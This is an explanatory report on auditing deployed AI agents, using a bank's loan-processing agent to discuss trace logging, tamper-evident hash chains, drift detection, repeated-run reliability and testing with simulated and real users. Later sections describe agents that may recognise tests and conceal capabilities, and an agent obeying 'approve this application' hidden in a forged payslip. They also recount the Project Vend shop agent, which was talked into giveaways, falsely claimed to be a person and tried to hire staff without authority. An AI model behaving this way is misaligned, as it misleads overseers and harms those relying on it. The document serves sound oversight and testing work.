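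An unfinished format can cause unnoticed errors in an audit. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's format replaced the field that names the model's provider. A query written for the old field would return nothing for newer traces, and the auditor might mistake that for a week without activity. OpenTelemetry also advises older software to keep producing the old version by default, so a bank could easily have both versions in one log. The bank should store the version number with every trace and rerun its standard queries on a known example after each update.

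The web-agent company TinyFish has a more basic objection, which is that OpenTelemetry's fields for an agent's identifier, name and version record which software ran, but not who authorised it, under which limits, or whether the limits held. The bank can add fields for these, as long as the companies it deals with understand them. Converting records to a common format afterwards has limited value because it can keep only what each source recorded. USC Viterbi's *The Auditable AI Ecosystem* lists a tool that does this conversion for 13 public datasets of agent runs.

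### Following a credit check into another company

Suppose the credit bureau now has its own agent, K, and the bank's agent, A, delegates a credit check to it. The applicant arrived in the country last year and has no credit history. All the records below share the trace identifier T-4471.

| Record | Kept by | Event | On behalf of | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, 10:00:00 | Bank | Clerk 7 tells agent A to process the application | Bank | None |
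| B2, 10:00:41 | Bank | Agent A delegates a credit check to agent K, which may read one credit file until 10:30 | Bank, clerk 7 | B1 |
| C1, 10:00:42 | Bureau | Agent K searches for the applicant's file and finds none | Bank, through agent A | B2 |
| C2, 10:00:44 | Bureau | Agent K returns a score of 0 | Bank, through agent A | C1 |
| B3, 10:00:45 | Bank | Agent A flags the application for a low score | Bank, clerk 7 | C2 |

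If each company keeps only its own log, with its own numbering, the links from B2 to C1 and from C2 to B3 are lost. The bank sees a score of 0 followed by a flag and concludes that the applicant has terrible credit. The bureau sees a search that found nothing and doesn't know that anyone treated this as bad news. Both logs may be accurate, but only someone who can compare C1 with B3 will notice that the agent flagged a person for having no history. The bureau also loses the evidence that a particular instruction justified opening the file. It knows that the request came with the bank's credentials, but not which clerk or application prompted it.

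An investigator could try to match the logs by time. That works for one request at 10:00:41, but not if the bank's agent sends thirty requests in the same second or if agent K passes some of them to sub-agents.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant write its own records while a shared "audit context" travels with the request. The context holds the trace identifier, a reference to the preceding event and the chain of people and agents who passed the task along. Participants may add to the chain but may not remove or reorder anyone already on it. Anyone with access to both logs can join them through the identifiers, so no central database is needed. The bureau should record the request as it arrived, not as the bank's agent described it. If agent A asked for one file according to B2 but twelve according to C1, an auditor can use the discrepancy as evidence.

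This depends on the bureau's cooperation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the participants. Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them. The bank can start with the few suppliers its agent calls in nearly every run and require the shared identifier in their contracts.

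Once a link is gone, researchers can sometimes recover part of it from the text that agents leave behind. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's wording. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, although the methods they compared it with reached 4% at most. The bank and the bureau would both have to install the pattern beforehand, and it still wouldn't show whether agent K had permission to open the file.

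### Making later changes visible

The applicant complains, and someone at the bank edits record B3 to add that an officer reviewed the flag. An auditor who opens the log a month later needs a way to tell that the record was changed.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the current record and the previous fingerprint together. For the bank's three records, with H as the hash function:

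h1 = H(B1)

h2 = H(B2, h1)

h3 = H(B3, h2)

If someone edits B2, h2 changes. Because h2 is an input to h3, h3 changes too, and so does every fingerprint after it. When the auditor recalculates the chain, it no longer matches the stored fingerprints.

But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints too. They can edit B3, replace h3, and leave a consistent chain. To prevent this, the bank has to store a fingerprint somewhere that person can't reach. If it sends the latest one to an outside firm every midnight, the auditor can detect any change made after that midnight to an earlier record. The auditor still can't detect an edit made before the next deposit, such as a change at six in the evening to a record from ten that morning, so the interval between deposits matters.

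Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and records with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Even signatures don't replace the outside copy, because a signature shows only that whoever holds the key approved the record. If the bank holds the key, it can sign the edited version as easily as the original.

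Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records with a transparency log, a service that accepts only additions, issues a receipt for each one and shows every reader the same history. The receipt shows that the record existed in this form when the bank registered it. They also propose an optional attestation, which is evidence about the software and settings that produced the record. It helps an auditor judge whether the record came from the agent's real environment or was typed by a person.

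None of this proves that the bank recorded everything. If agent A made a second credit check and never logged it, the chain would still be intact. A false record also gets a valid fingerprint. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their measures, which don't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that marking the start and end of each phase may help, but they treat the problem as open. A start marker without an end marker would at least show the auditor which phase to investigate.

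The bank can also compare its log with records that the agent doesn't write. If the bureau bills it for 1,030 credit checks in a week and the log contains 1,000, then either the log is missing 30 checks or the bill is wrong. This comparison misses a gap in the log only if the bureau's count has the same gap. AT&T's system used the same kind of arithmetic on its bills.

### What it costs to keep these records

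Recording probably won't slow the bank's agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. If the bank's agent handles 1,000 applications a week and makes 20 calls for each, the delays would total less than three minutes a week.

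Storage is cheap at this scale too. At 5 kilobytes per record, the same 20,000 calls a week would take up about 5 gigabytes a year, excluding the passport scans. The bank will spend more on securing the log and paying people to read it, and running monitors over it is a separate expense. But complete traces may be too expensive for a company with millions of runs a day.

One remedy is for the bank to log every approval, change of permission and message to another company in full, and only summarise routine reads. Chan and colleagues likewise think that closer recording makes sense where the risk is higher. But somebody might delete a field to save space and make it impossible to tell whether the agent followed a rule. The bank can avoid this by listing the fields that each row of its risk register needs. For example, the row on waived proof of address needs the stored notes that the agent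 read, so the bank has to keep them.

Keeping full traces for only a sample of runs saves more storage, but it also loses more information. Suppose the bank keeps full traces for a random 10% of runs, and the agent wrongly waives proof of address in 5 of 1,000 approvals. The chance that the sample misses all 5 is about 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Sampling is adequate for estimating how often common events occur, but it won't reliably catch rare failures. The bank will also have no full trace for about nine out of ten applicants who complain.

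Sampling also causes trouble between companies. If the bank and the bureau each pick 10% of runs independently, they'll both have full traces for only 1%. The bank should decide at the start of a run whether to keep the full trace, and send that decision to the bureau with the trace identifier.

### Privacy, custody and retention

The privacy objection is harder to answer than the cost objection. The bank's traces contain passport numbers, salaries and an officer's remarks about named people. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents do more of people's tasks, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Companies that run agents for many people also make surveillance easier, because they hold those people's records in one place.

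They suggest limiting both how much detail someone sees and how many records. A bank manager might see only weekly totals. An auditor could get traces without names, but only those matching an approved search, such as all flags on applicants without a credit history. Someone investigating one complaint could ask for that applicant's full trace but would have to give a reason. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures trading, already collects identifiable data only on traders above a certain size, which lets it combine their accounts at different brokers.

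Kuehlewind and Birkholz want to build some of the protection into the records. The public log would receive only a fingerprint of a conversation, while the bank keeps the text. The agent could use a different identifier with each service, so the credit bureau and the identity service can't combine their records to follow one applicant. When a request leaves the bank, an opaque code could replace the chain of names, and only the bank could translate it back. The bureau wouldn't see the clerk's name, but the records would keep the link that an auditor needs.

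Even with these measures, a receipt that contains no text reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. Fingerprints also protect short entries poorly. If the record is just a credit score from 0 to 999, anyone can compute all 1,000 fingerprints and see which one matches. The bank should add a long, secret random number to such entries before hashing them.

Separate custody partly addresses both the privacy objection and the worry about tampering. The bank stores the contents, and an outside party stores the fingerprints. This prevents the outside party from reading anyone's payslip and the bank from rewriting an old record unnoticed. Within the bank, the team that runs the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

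The last decision is how long to keep the logs. In 2024 even Google's no-logging option kept logs for 72 hours, according to Chan and colleagues, but that is too short to trace harm that builds up slowly. They argue that logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired, especially if a later agent takes over its memory. The bank's agent was waiving proof of address too freely by the fifth month because of a note from the third week. If the bank had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have found the waivers but not the note that led to them.

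The bank doesn't have to keep every part of a trace for the same length of time. It could delete passport scans fairly soon and keep the short records of actions, permissions and memory changes for years. If the chain contains only the scan's fingerprint, deleting the scan doesn't break the chain. If the applicant later produces a copy of the same file, the auditor can confirm that it matches the fingerprint. Without a copy, nobody can check again whether the agent read the passport correctly, so the fraud team should finish its review before the bank deletes the scan.

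## Testing the same agent repeatedly over time

A log shows what the agent did with last week's applicants, but not whether the agent has changed, because this week's applicants and documents are different. To find out, the bank has to give the agent the same tasks again. The bank records the agent's version and everything the agent depends on, measures a baseline on tasks it keeps hidden, repeats each task several times and compares the results. If the results differ, the bank looks for the cause in the model, instructions, memory, tools or data.

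Researchers have written far less about testing an agent repeatedly over time than about testing it once. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. Of these, 105 are about how agents behave and only 14 are about whether a result stays valid over time. One person screened the papers, and the count doesn't measure their quality.

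### Listing what the agent depends on

In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) describe an agent built by staff without engineering training in the legal department of a major aerospace company. After the agent began to handle sensitive work, somebody asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly and who would be alerted, and nobody could answer. Levy and Berger don't report that the agent failed, so the case is evidence of a missing safeguard rather than of harm.

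A framework published in July 2026 starts with a dependency map, a list of everything the agent needs to function. A readiness contract then sets the minimum observable conditions for using the agent. Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after any relevant change, and sends each failure to a named owner with a diagnosis and a suggested repair. If the agent does important recurring work, a failed check may also restrict its use until someone fixes the problem.

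The bank's version could look like this.

| Dependency | What the bank records | Readiness check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, dated version and settings | The model responds with the approved settings |
| Instructions | Full text and its fingerprint | The fingerprint matches the approved text |
| Memory | A dated copy of the stored notes | No unreviewed note mentions waiving a document |
| Identity service | The fields it returns | A made-up passport returns every expected field |
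| Credit bureau | Data format and version | A test person without a credit history comes back blank |
| Sanctions list | Date of the list | The list is less than a day old |
| Owner | Name of the responsible team | Someone on the team answers a test alert |

The bank could run all seven checks every morning. The fifth would have caught the bureau's switch from a blank to a zero before the agent flagged anyone because of it. But all seven could pass even if the model had started misreading passports, so the bank also needs to test the agent's work. Levy and Berger include some representative tasks in their contracts, and they say the aim is to catch operational failures early, not to prove that the agent is correct.

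The evidence so far is thin. A prototype auditor, built from a customised chatbot, reached the expected decision in all six test scenarios, but its developers had written both the scenarios and the expected findings. The test didn't measure how many real failures the auditor would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. The auditor also runs on a language model, so it can drift too. Its practice of reporting "unknown" instead of a pass when it can't verify a condition is worth copying.

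### Why the model's name isn't enough

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it was unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had evaluated it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses this episode to argue that an audit can lapse without anybody noticing. If the auditor can't tell whether the system has changed, the organization relying on the audit must either repeat it on a fixed schedule or treat every run as possibly coming from an unaudited system.

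They also measured how much the configuration behind a fixed model name varies. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same request repeatedly to six OpenAI model names and recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration that served the request. Each name received 11,600 requests and returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Four of the names included a date, which customers usually take to mean that the version is frozen, but even these returned 37 to 163 codes. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't prove that behaviour has changed. But the result means the bank can't use the code to confirm that it is still dealing with the system it tested.

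*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its token probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and some providers disclose the highest of these. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where providers offer models) every hour for more than four months. The probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process requests in varying batches, so the method compares averages over 24 requests before and after each moment. It flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 were in models whose weights anyone can download, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

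Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. Of the four providers the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one detection probably reflected only a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. Both studies include the same dated version of GPT-4o. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025, whereas Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for it the following spring. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that many of the codes may make little difference to what the model writes.

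The hourly probe costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, so the bank should use it if its provider discloses the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats such probes as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters have changed. The bank needs to know whether the agent still catches forgeries and requires proof of address. A new model might still do both, and an unchanged model might waive proof of address because of a new note in memory. A change detected by the probe is therefore a good reason to run the full test early, but the probe can't replace that test.

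### Building a baseline

The bank should keep most of its test tasks hidden from the developer. A developer who knows the 40 forged passports can improve the agent on those 40 without improving it on others. Vadlamani and colleagues give two older examples of gamed tests: a dispute in the 1990s over Sun Microsystems' results on a software benchmark, and Volkswagen's emissions scandal. The developer still needs some examples to find faults, so the bank can release a small separate set. The bank should also replace a few hidden tasks every quarter, and run the old and new tasks side by side once so that scores stay comparable.

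Before each run, the bank restores the test database to its starting state so that an account opened in one attempt cannot affect the next. It does not clear the agent's memory, because that would hide any drift caused by the agent's stored notes. To measure that drift, the bank can run the tasks once with the memory it originally approved and once with a copy of the current memory. The difference shows how changes to the agent's notes have affected its scores.

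The score should depend on what the agent changed rather than on what it said. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds, updating insurance claims and granting staff access to software, and compared the final state of each database with the correct one. Of the 79,853 failed runs analysed, 81% ended cleanly after the agent used at least one tool that changes something. A tester who checked only for a polite closing message and a completed action would have passed all of these runs. In 43% of the failures, the agent had made an extra, unwanted change.

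A baseline should also include the tools the agent called and their order. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests and scored how similar the runs were. Agents scored 0.87 out of 1 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. Where the choice and order of tools was consistent, agents completed 90% of tasks correctly, compared with 61% where it wasn't. Differences in arguments were not significantly linked to success. The bank should therefore investigate a change in tool order even if the score hasn't changed yet. The finding about arguments is less safe to apply there, since searching the sanctions list for a nickname instead of the full legal name would be a serious error.

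### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

One success shows that the agent can do a task, but not that it will do it next time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. Their benchmark gave customer-service agents a database, tools and a set of rules, with a language model playing the customer. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is

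C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For example, if the bank's agent handles one application correctly in 8 of 10 attempts and k is 2, then 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, and the estimate is 62%.

In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

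If an agent succeeds at every task 90% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row (pass^8) is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. But tasks are rarely equally difficult. Suppose the agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. The average is still 90%, but pass^8 is also 90%. For any given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. If that had been true in the GPT-4o test, its 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of about 2% instead of 25%.

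The results of Li and colleagues, who ran each task 20 times, show the same thing with newer models.

| Model | Success in a single run | Estimated pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeed almost equally often on single runs, but Claude Opus 5 is much more consistent. GPT-6 Astra succeeds less often than GPT-5.4, yet a bank might reasonably prefer it. If an agent always fails at the same kinds of application, the bank can send those to its staff, which it can't do when failures are scattered unpredictably across all kinds.

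Pass^k figures are comparable only if the testers estimated them the same way. Li and colleagues use (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n runs, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs has a pass^20 of 36%. The formula in *τ-bench* would give it zero. Because Li and colleagues' formula gives partial credit for such tasks, GPT-5.4 has a pass^20 of 30.6% even though it passed only 25% of the tasks every time.

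### What a clean record proves

If the agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that the agent never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make it even lower. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

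The bank's register allows one unjustified waiver of proof of address in 200 approvals, or 0.5%. For good evidence that the agent stays within that limit, the bank would need about 600 runs without a failure. Missing 2 of the 40 forged passports is a miss rate of 5%, but with so few forgeries the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the applications are a fair sample. Thirty attempts at each of ten applications also make 300 runs, but they provide very little evidence about how the agent would handle any other application.

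### Changed behaviour and lost ability

After the developer's update, the agent catches 31 of the 40 forgeries instead of 38. The bank should compare the results passport by passport. Suppose the new version misses eight forgeries that the old one caught, and catches one that the old one missed. If the update had made no difference, each of these nine changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 4%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies similar paired tests to repeated runs to find individual tasks at which an agent has become more or less reliable. The bank can do the same by running those nine passports ten times with each version.

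A lower score doesn't always mean that the agent has lost an ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is an early example of comparing versions with benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues point out that it needed thousands of queries and compared versions that were openly different. Benchmark scores also depend on which questions are asked and how the answers are marked, and either can mislead. Suppose the new version of a bank's agent reads birth dates as well as the old one but writes "3 April 1990" instead of "1990-04-03". A marking program that expects the old format will count every date as an error. The bank's own software may reject the new format too, but the bank can fix that with one line of instructions.

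The choice of test cases can also make an agent look better when it has become worse. If the bank tested only forgeries, an agent that had started to call every passport forged would score 40 out of 40, although it could no longer tell forged passports from real ones. The bank's test also contains 460 honest applications, so a rise in false flags will show up next to the better score.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, three times each. In 31% of the 876 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For ten of the models, more than half of the steps missing from failed runs appeared in another run of the same task. Those models could perform these steps, but not reliably. If the bank's agent catches a certain forgery in 4 of 10 attempts, clearer instructions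 or a mandatory second check may be enough. If it never catches the forgery, even with a better scan and a direct question about the printed strip, it has probably lost the ability.

### Checking after every run without constant false alarms

The bank doesn't want to wait months to learn that the agent has got worse, but if it applies an ordinary significance test after every run, it will get too many false alarms. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the bank uses it once. If the bank tests new data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If it instead retests one growing set of results, the chance rises more slowly because the tests share data, but it still reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests. If the bank keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is practically certain.

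A sequential test avoids this problem. Suppose the approved agent handles 2% of test applications wrongly, and the bank fears a rise to 6%. The bank starts with a score of 1. After each failure it multiplies the score by 3, because a failure is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%. After each success it multiplies the score by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, because a success is slightly less likely at the higher rate. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

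For example, the alarm goes off if the third failure occurs within the first ten runs, because three failures and at most seven successes give a score of at least 20. It also goes off if the fourth failure occurs within the first 37 runs, or the fifth within the first 64.

The limit on false alarms follows from the multipliers. If the failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

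so the expected score stays at 1. Suppose the bank stops when the score reaches 20 or after some fixed number of runs, whichever comes first, and call the chance of reaching 20 by then q. Those cases alone contribute at least 20 × q to the expected score, which is 1, so q can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. The fixed number of runs can be as large as the bank likes. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone looks.

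To see how fast the test works, take logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. At a failure rate of 6%, each run adds on average

0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267

to the logarithm of the score. The alarm needs ln 20, or about 3.0, so detection takes about 112 runs on average. The real average is somewhat higher, between 125 and 130 runs, because the last failure usually carries the score past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. At 40 test applications a day, the bank would typically notice within three or four days.

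The 5% limit assumes that every run is scored correctly and that each run's chance of failure is no more than 2%, whatever happened in earlier runs. The bank can approximate the second condition by drawing each task at random from the same pool and resetting everything between runs. But if the identity service is down for an hour, thirty runs may fail together. The resulting alarm would be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent had changed.

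The bank also has to know the baseline rate. If it measured 6 failures in 300 runs, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and a true rate of 4% would set off the alarm even though nothing had changed. It is safer to replace the measured 2% with the highest rate the bank will tolerate and recalculate the multipliers.

The test is designed to detect a particular deterioration and can miss a smaller one. At a failure rate below about 3.7%, successes shrink the score faster than failures raise it, so a rise from 2% to 3% may never cause an alarm. A late change is also harder to detect. After 200 runs at 2%, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.02, and an agent that then begins to fail 6% of the time needs about 140 runs to bring it back to 1. The bank can restart the score at 1 after each known update, accepting a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time. For unannounced changes,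 it can use CUSUM, an older method that Chauvin and colleagues suggest for their own probe. CUSUM resets the score to 1 whenever it would fall below 1. This speeds up detection, but a false alarm will eventually occur.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose that all auditing of deployed systems should work this way, as the monitoring of constraint violations under uncertainty. The auditor turns a desired property, such as fairness or safety, into a measurable constraint, estimates the risk that the system is violating it, and calls for intervention when that risk becomes too high. Their position paper offers a direction and some relevant statistical methods, but not a tested procedure.

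The proposal suits the bank's test applications better than its real ones. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answers for real applications may arrive late or never. They also point out that people haven't defined safety nearly as precisely as some forms of fairness.

### Finding the cause of a change

An alarm means that the failure rate has probably risen, but it doesn't show why. The bank can use the dependency map to list possible causes, then restore one component at a time to its approved state and repeat the test.

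Suppose the bank rewrote the agent's instructions in the same week that the developer updated the model. It tries all four combinations on the 40 forgeries:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 38 caught | 38 caught |
| New model | 37 caught | 31 caught |

Neither change does much harm alone, but the new model fails with the new instructions, perhaps because they tell the agent to work quickly and the new model follows that instruction more literally. If the bank had tested only the new model with the old instructions, it would have wrongly cleared the update. Testing every combination of old and new versions of five components would take 32 rounds, so the bank should begin with the components that changed recently. It also needs access to the old model, so its contract can require the developer to keep each version available for some months.

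Traces can help locate the cause of a failure. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the recorded trace and scores each stage separately. It checks whether the instruction survived intact, whether the plan made sense, and whether the agent retrieved the right memory. It then checks whether the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right arguments, whether the tool returned a correct result, and whether the final answer matched that result. If the credit bureau returns a zero for someone without a credit history, the fault lies in the tool's output, and rewriting the agent's plan won't help.

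Nag and colleagues tried the program on five models and nine tasks. One of those five models judged all the traces, so the scores it gave need independent confirmation. When such a program identifies a stage, the bank can treat that stage as a lead and check it by restoring the component and running the task again.

The program also separates agents that recognise and refuse a malicious instruction from those that avoid harm only because they didn't understand the task. This matters for a baseline because the old version of an agent might pass a test only through inability. For example, it might miss the words "approve this application" hidden in a forged payslip because it can't read such small print. A version with a better model could read the words and obey them, and so fail the test because it had gained an ability.

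### When the agent recognises the test

These comparisons are less useful if the agent recognises the test. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) warns, without giving measurements, that a capable agent may then alter its behaviour or conceal what it can do. Even without any intent, the agent may handle made-up applicants with neat payslips and invented streets differently from real people who send blurred photographs. Repeating the test doesn't help, because an agent that recognises it every time will still produce a stable score.

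The bank can make its tests more realistic by building them from real traces. It takes past applications and replaces the names and numbers, but keeps the poorly lit images, missing pages and odd upload order. This removes many of the signs that an application is a test. It also brings the mix of cases closer to the agent's real workload, which a tester inventing applications is unlikely to match.

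The bank knows the right answer only for applications whose outcome later became clear, so the forgeries in a test built from real traces will be ones that somebody eventually caught. Such a test reveals little about how well the agent detects forgeries good enough to escape everyone. It also leaves out fraud methods that appear after the traces were recorded. The traces include the credit bureau's reply only to the question that the agent asked at the time. If the new version asks a different question, the bank needs a simulated bureau to answer it, and the simulation may again reveal to the agent that it is being tested. An agent that still has a note about a case in memory may still recognize the case after the bank changes the names.

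The bank can measure part of what remains by comparing ordinary tests with disguised ones, as the fourth row of its register requires. The limit there is a gap of 5 percentage points, with 200 forgeries in each kind of test. If the agent catches around 95% of forgeries, chance alone will make it appear to do worse on the disguised tests by that much roughly once in fifty comparisons. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the measured gap will exceed the limit only about half the time. To detect such a gap reliably, the bank needs to use several times as many forgeries or combine the results of several months. A gap close to zero could mean that the agent treats everyone alike, or that it recognises the disguised tests too.

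## Testing agents with people and with other agents

The tests described so far give the agent files and a simulated credit bureau. Real applicants argue, come back the next day with a different document and tell their friends what worked. The real bureau may answer through its own agent. The bank can simulate the people and agents its agent will meet, recruit people to play applicants, test jointly with other companies, or let the agent handle a few real applications. The tests become more realistic in roughly that order, but the agent's mistakes also become more likely to hurt somebody.

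### Why an agent that passes alone can fail in company

Suppose the bank accepts credit scores of 600 or more. To be careful, it tells its agent that if a score is within 10 points of that limit, it should repeat the check until two results in a row agree. The bureau takes 2 points off a person's score each time a lender searches their file, because a burst of searches can signal financial trouble.

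Someone with a score of 604 applies. The first check returns 604, the second 602 and the third 600. No two results match, so the agent keeps checking. The ninth check returns 588, which is too low to count as borderline, and the agent flags the applicant.

Both rules are sensible. The bank's tests would have missed the problem because its simulated bureau returns the same score no matter how many times the agent requests it. The bureau's tests would have missed it too, since each of the nine replies was correct.

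Mirto and colleagues trace this kind of surprise to the assumption in ordinary software testing that evidence about the components, plus tests of a limited set of interactions, supports claims about the whole system. In 2025 Reid and colleagues warned that this assumption can fail even when one organisation controls all the agents. They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, and comparing the results of several methods, because no method is reliable enough alone.

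### Simulated applicants and simulated agents

The cheapest method is to have a language model play the applicant, as *τ-bench* did with customers. The bank writes a character, such as an impatient nurse who has just moved and is paid by two hospitals, and lets the agent ask her for documents. The bank can run thousands of these conversations overnight and repeat them after every update, without refusing any real applicant an account.

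Testing an agent with a model that plays the user can show that a failure is possible, and it can compare two versions of the agent under the same conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how often the failure will happen, because the model may not behave as real users do. For example, a model playing an applicant may answer every question in full and never upload a photograph of the wrong document, while some real applicants will skip questions or upload the wrong file.

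The safety company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic then worked with Andon Labs on a real shop, partly because it thought simulations could show only some of what happens in a real business. Anthropic's accounts of the shop don't compare the same model's results in both settings, so they don't show how accurate the simulation was.

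The bank can measure how much simulated applicants differ from real ones by having a model play the applicants in 500 past applications and comparing the conversations with the originals. Suppose 30% of the real applicants whom the bank refused tried again within a day, but only 2% of the simulated ones did. The simulation may still be useful for testing first attempts, but it barely tests how the agent handles people who try again. The bank should also check whether the version of the agent that does better with simulated applicants also does better with real ones. If it doesn't, the bank shouldn't use the simulation to approve updates.

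Other companies' agents are harder to imitate because the bank rarely knows how they work. Reid and colleagues suggest building a range of plausible agents and testing against all of them, but warn that the results then depend heavily on the deployer's assumptions. They mention copies of the deployer's own agent as one option, but copies are likely to share its misunderstandings. If the bank's agent takes "verified" to mean that a passport is genuine, a copy playing the identity service will probably use the word the same way, and the test will pass.

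### What customers talked a shop agent into

Recruited participants can try things that no test designer thought of. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is an example, although it was also a small field trial because the goods and money were real. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with staff over Slack.

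In the first phase, Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into giving out discount codes and free items. When an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers qualified for its employee discount, it announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up easy profits, including an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For about a day, it claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer.

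For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made it look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also added a second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. After these changes, few weeks ended in a loss, but staff still found ways to mislead the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until somebody told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

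Anthropic changed several things at once and did not try to separate their effects, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to the new models. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes. It also reports that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. An agent can seem more resistant because its testers are bored, so a bank that uses the same 20 testers for a year should bring in new ones before concluding that its agent has improved.

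Anthropic then tested Claudius, its vending machine agent, with new people. In mid-November 2025 it installed a machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal for a three-week trial. The first version was strict while only a few people used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a period of free goods. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

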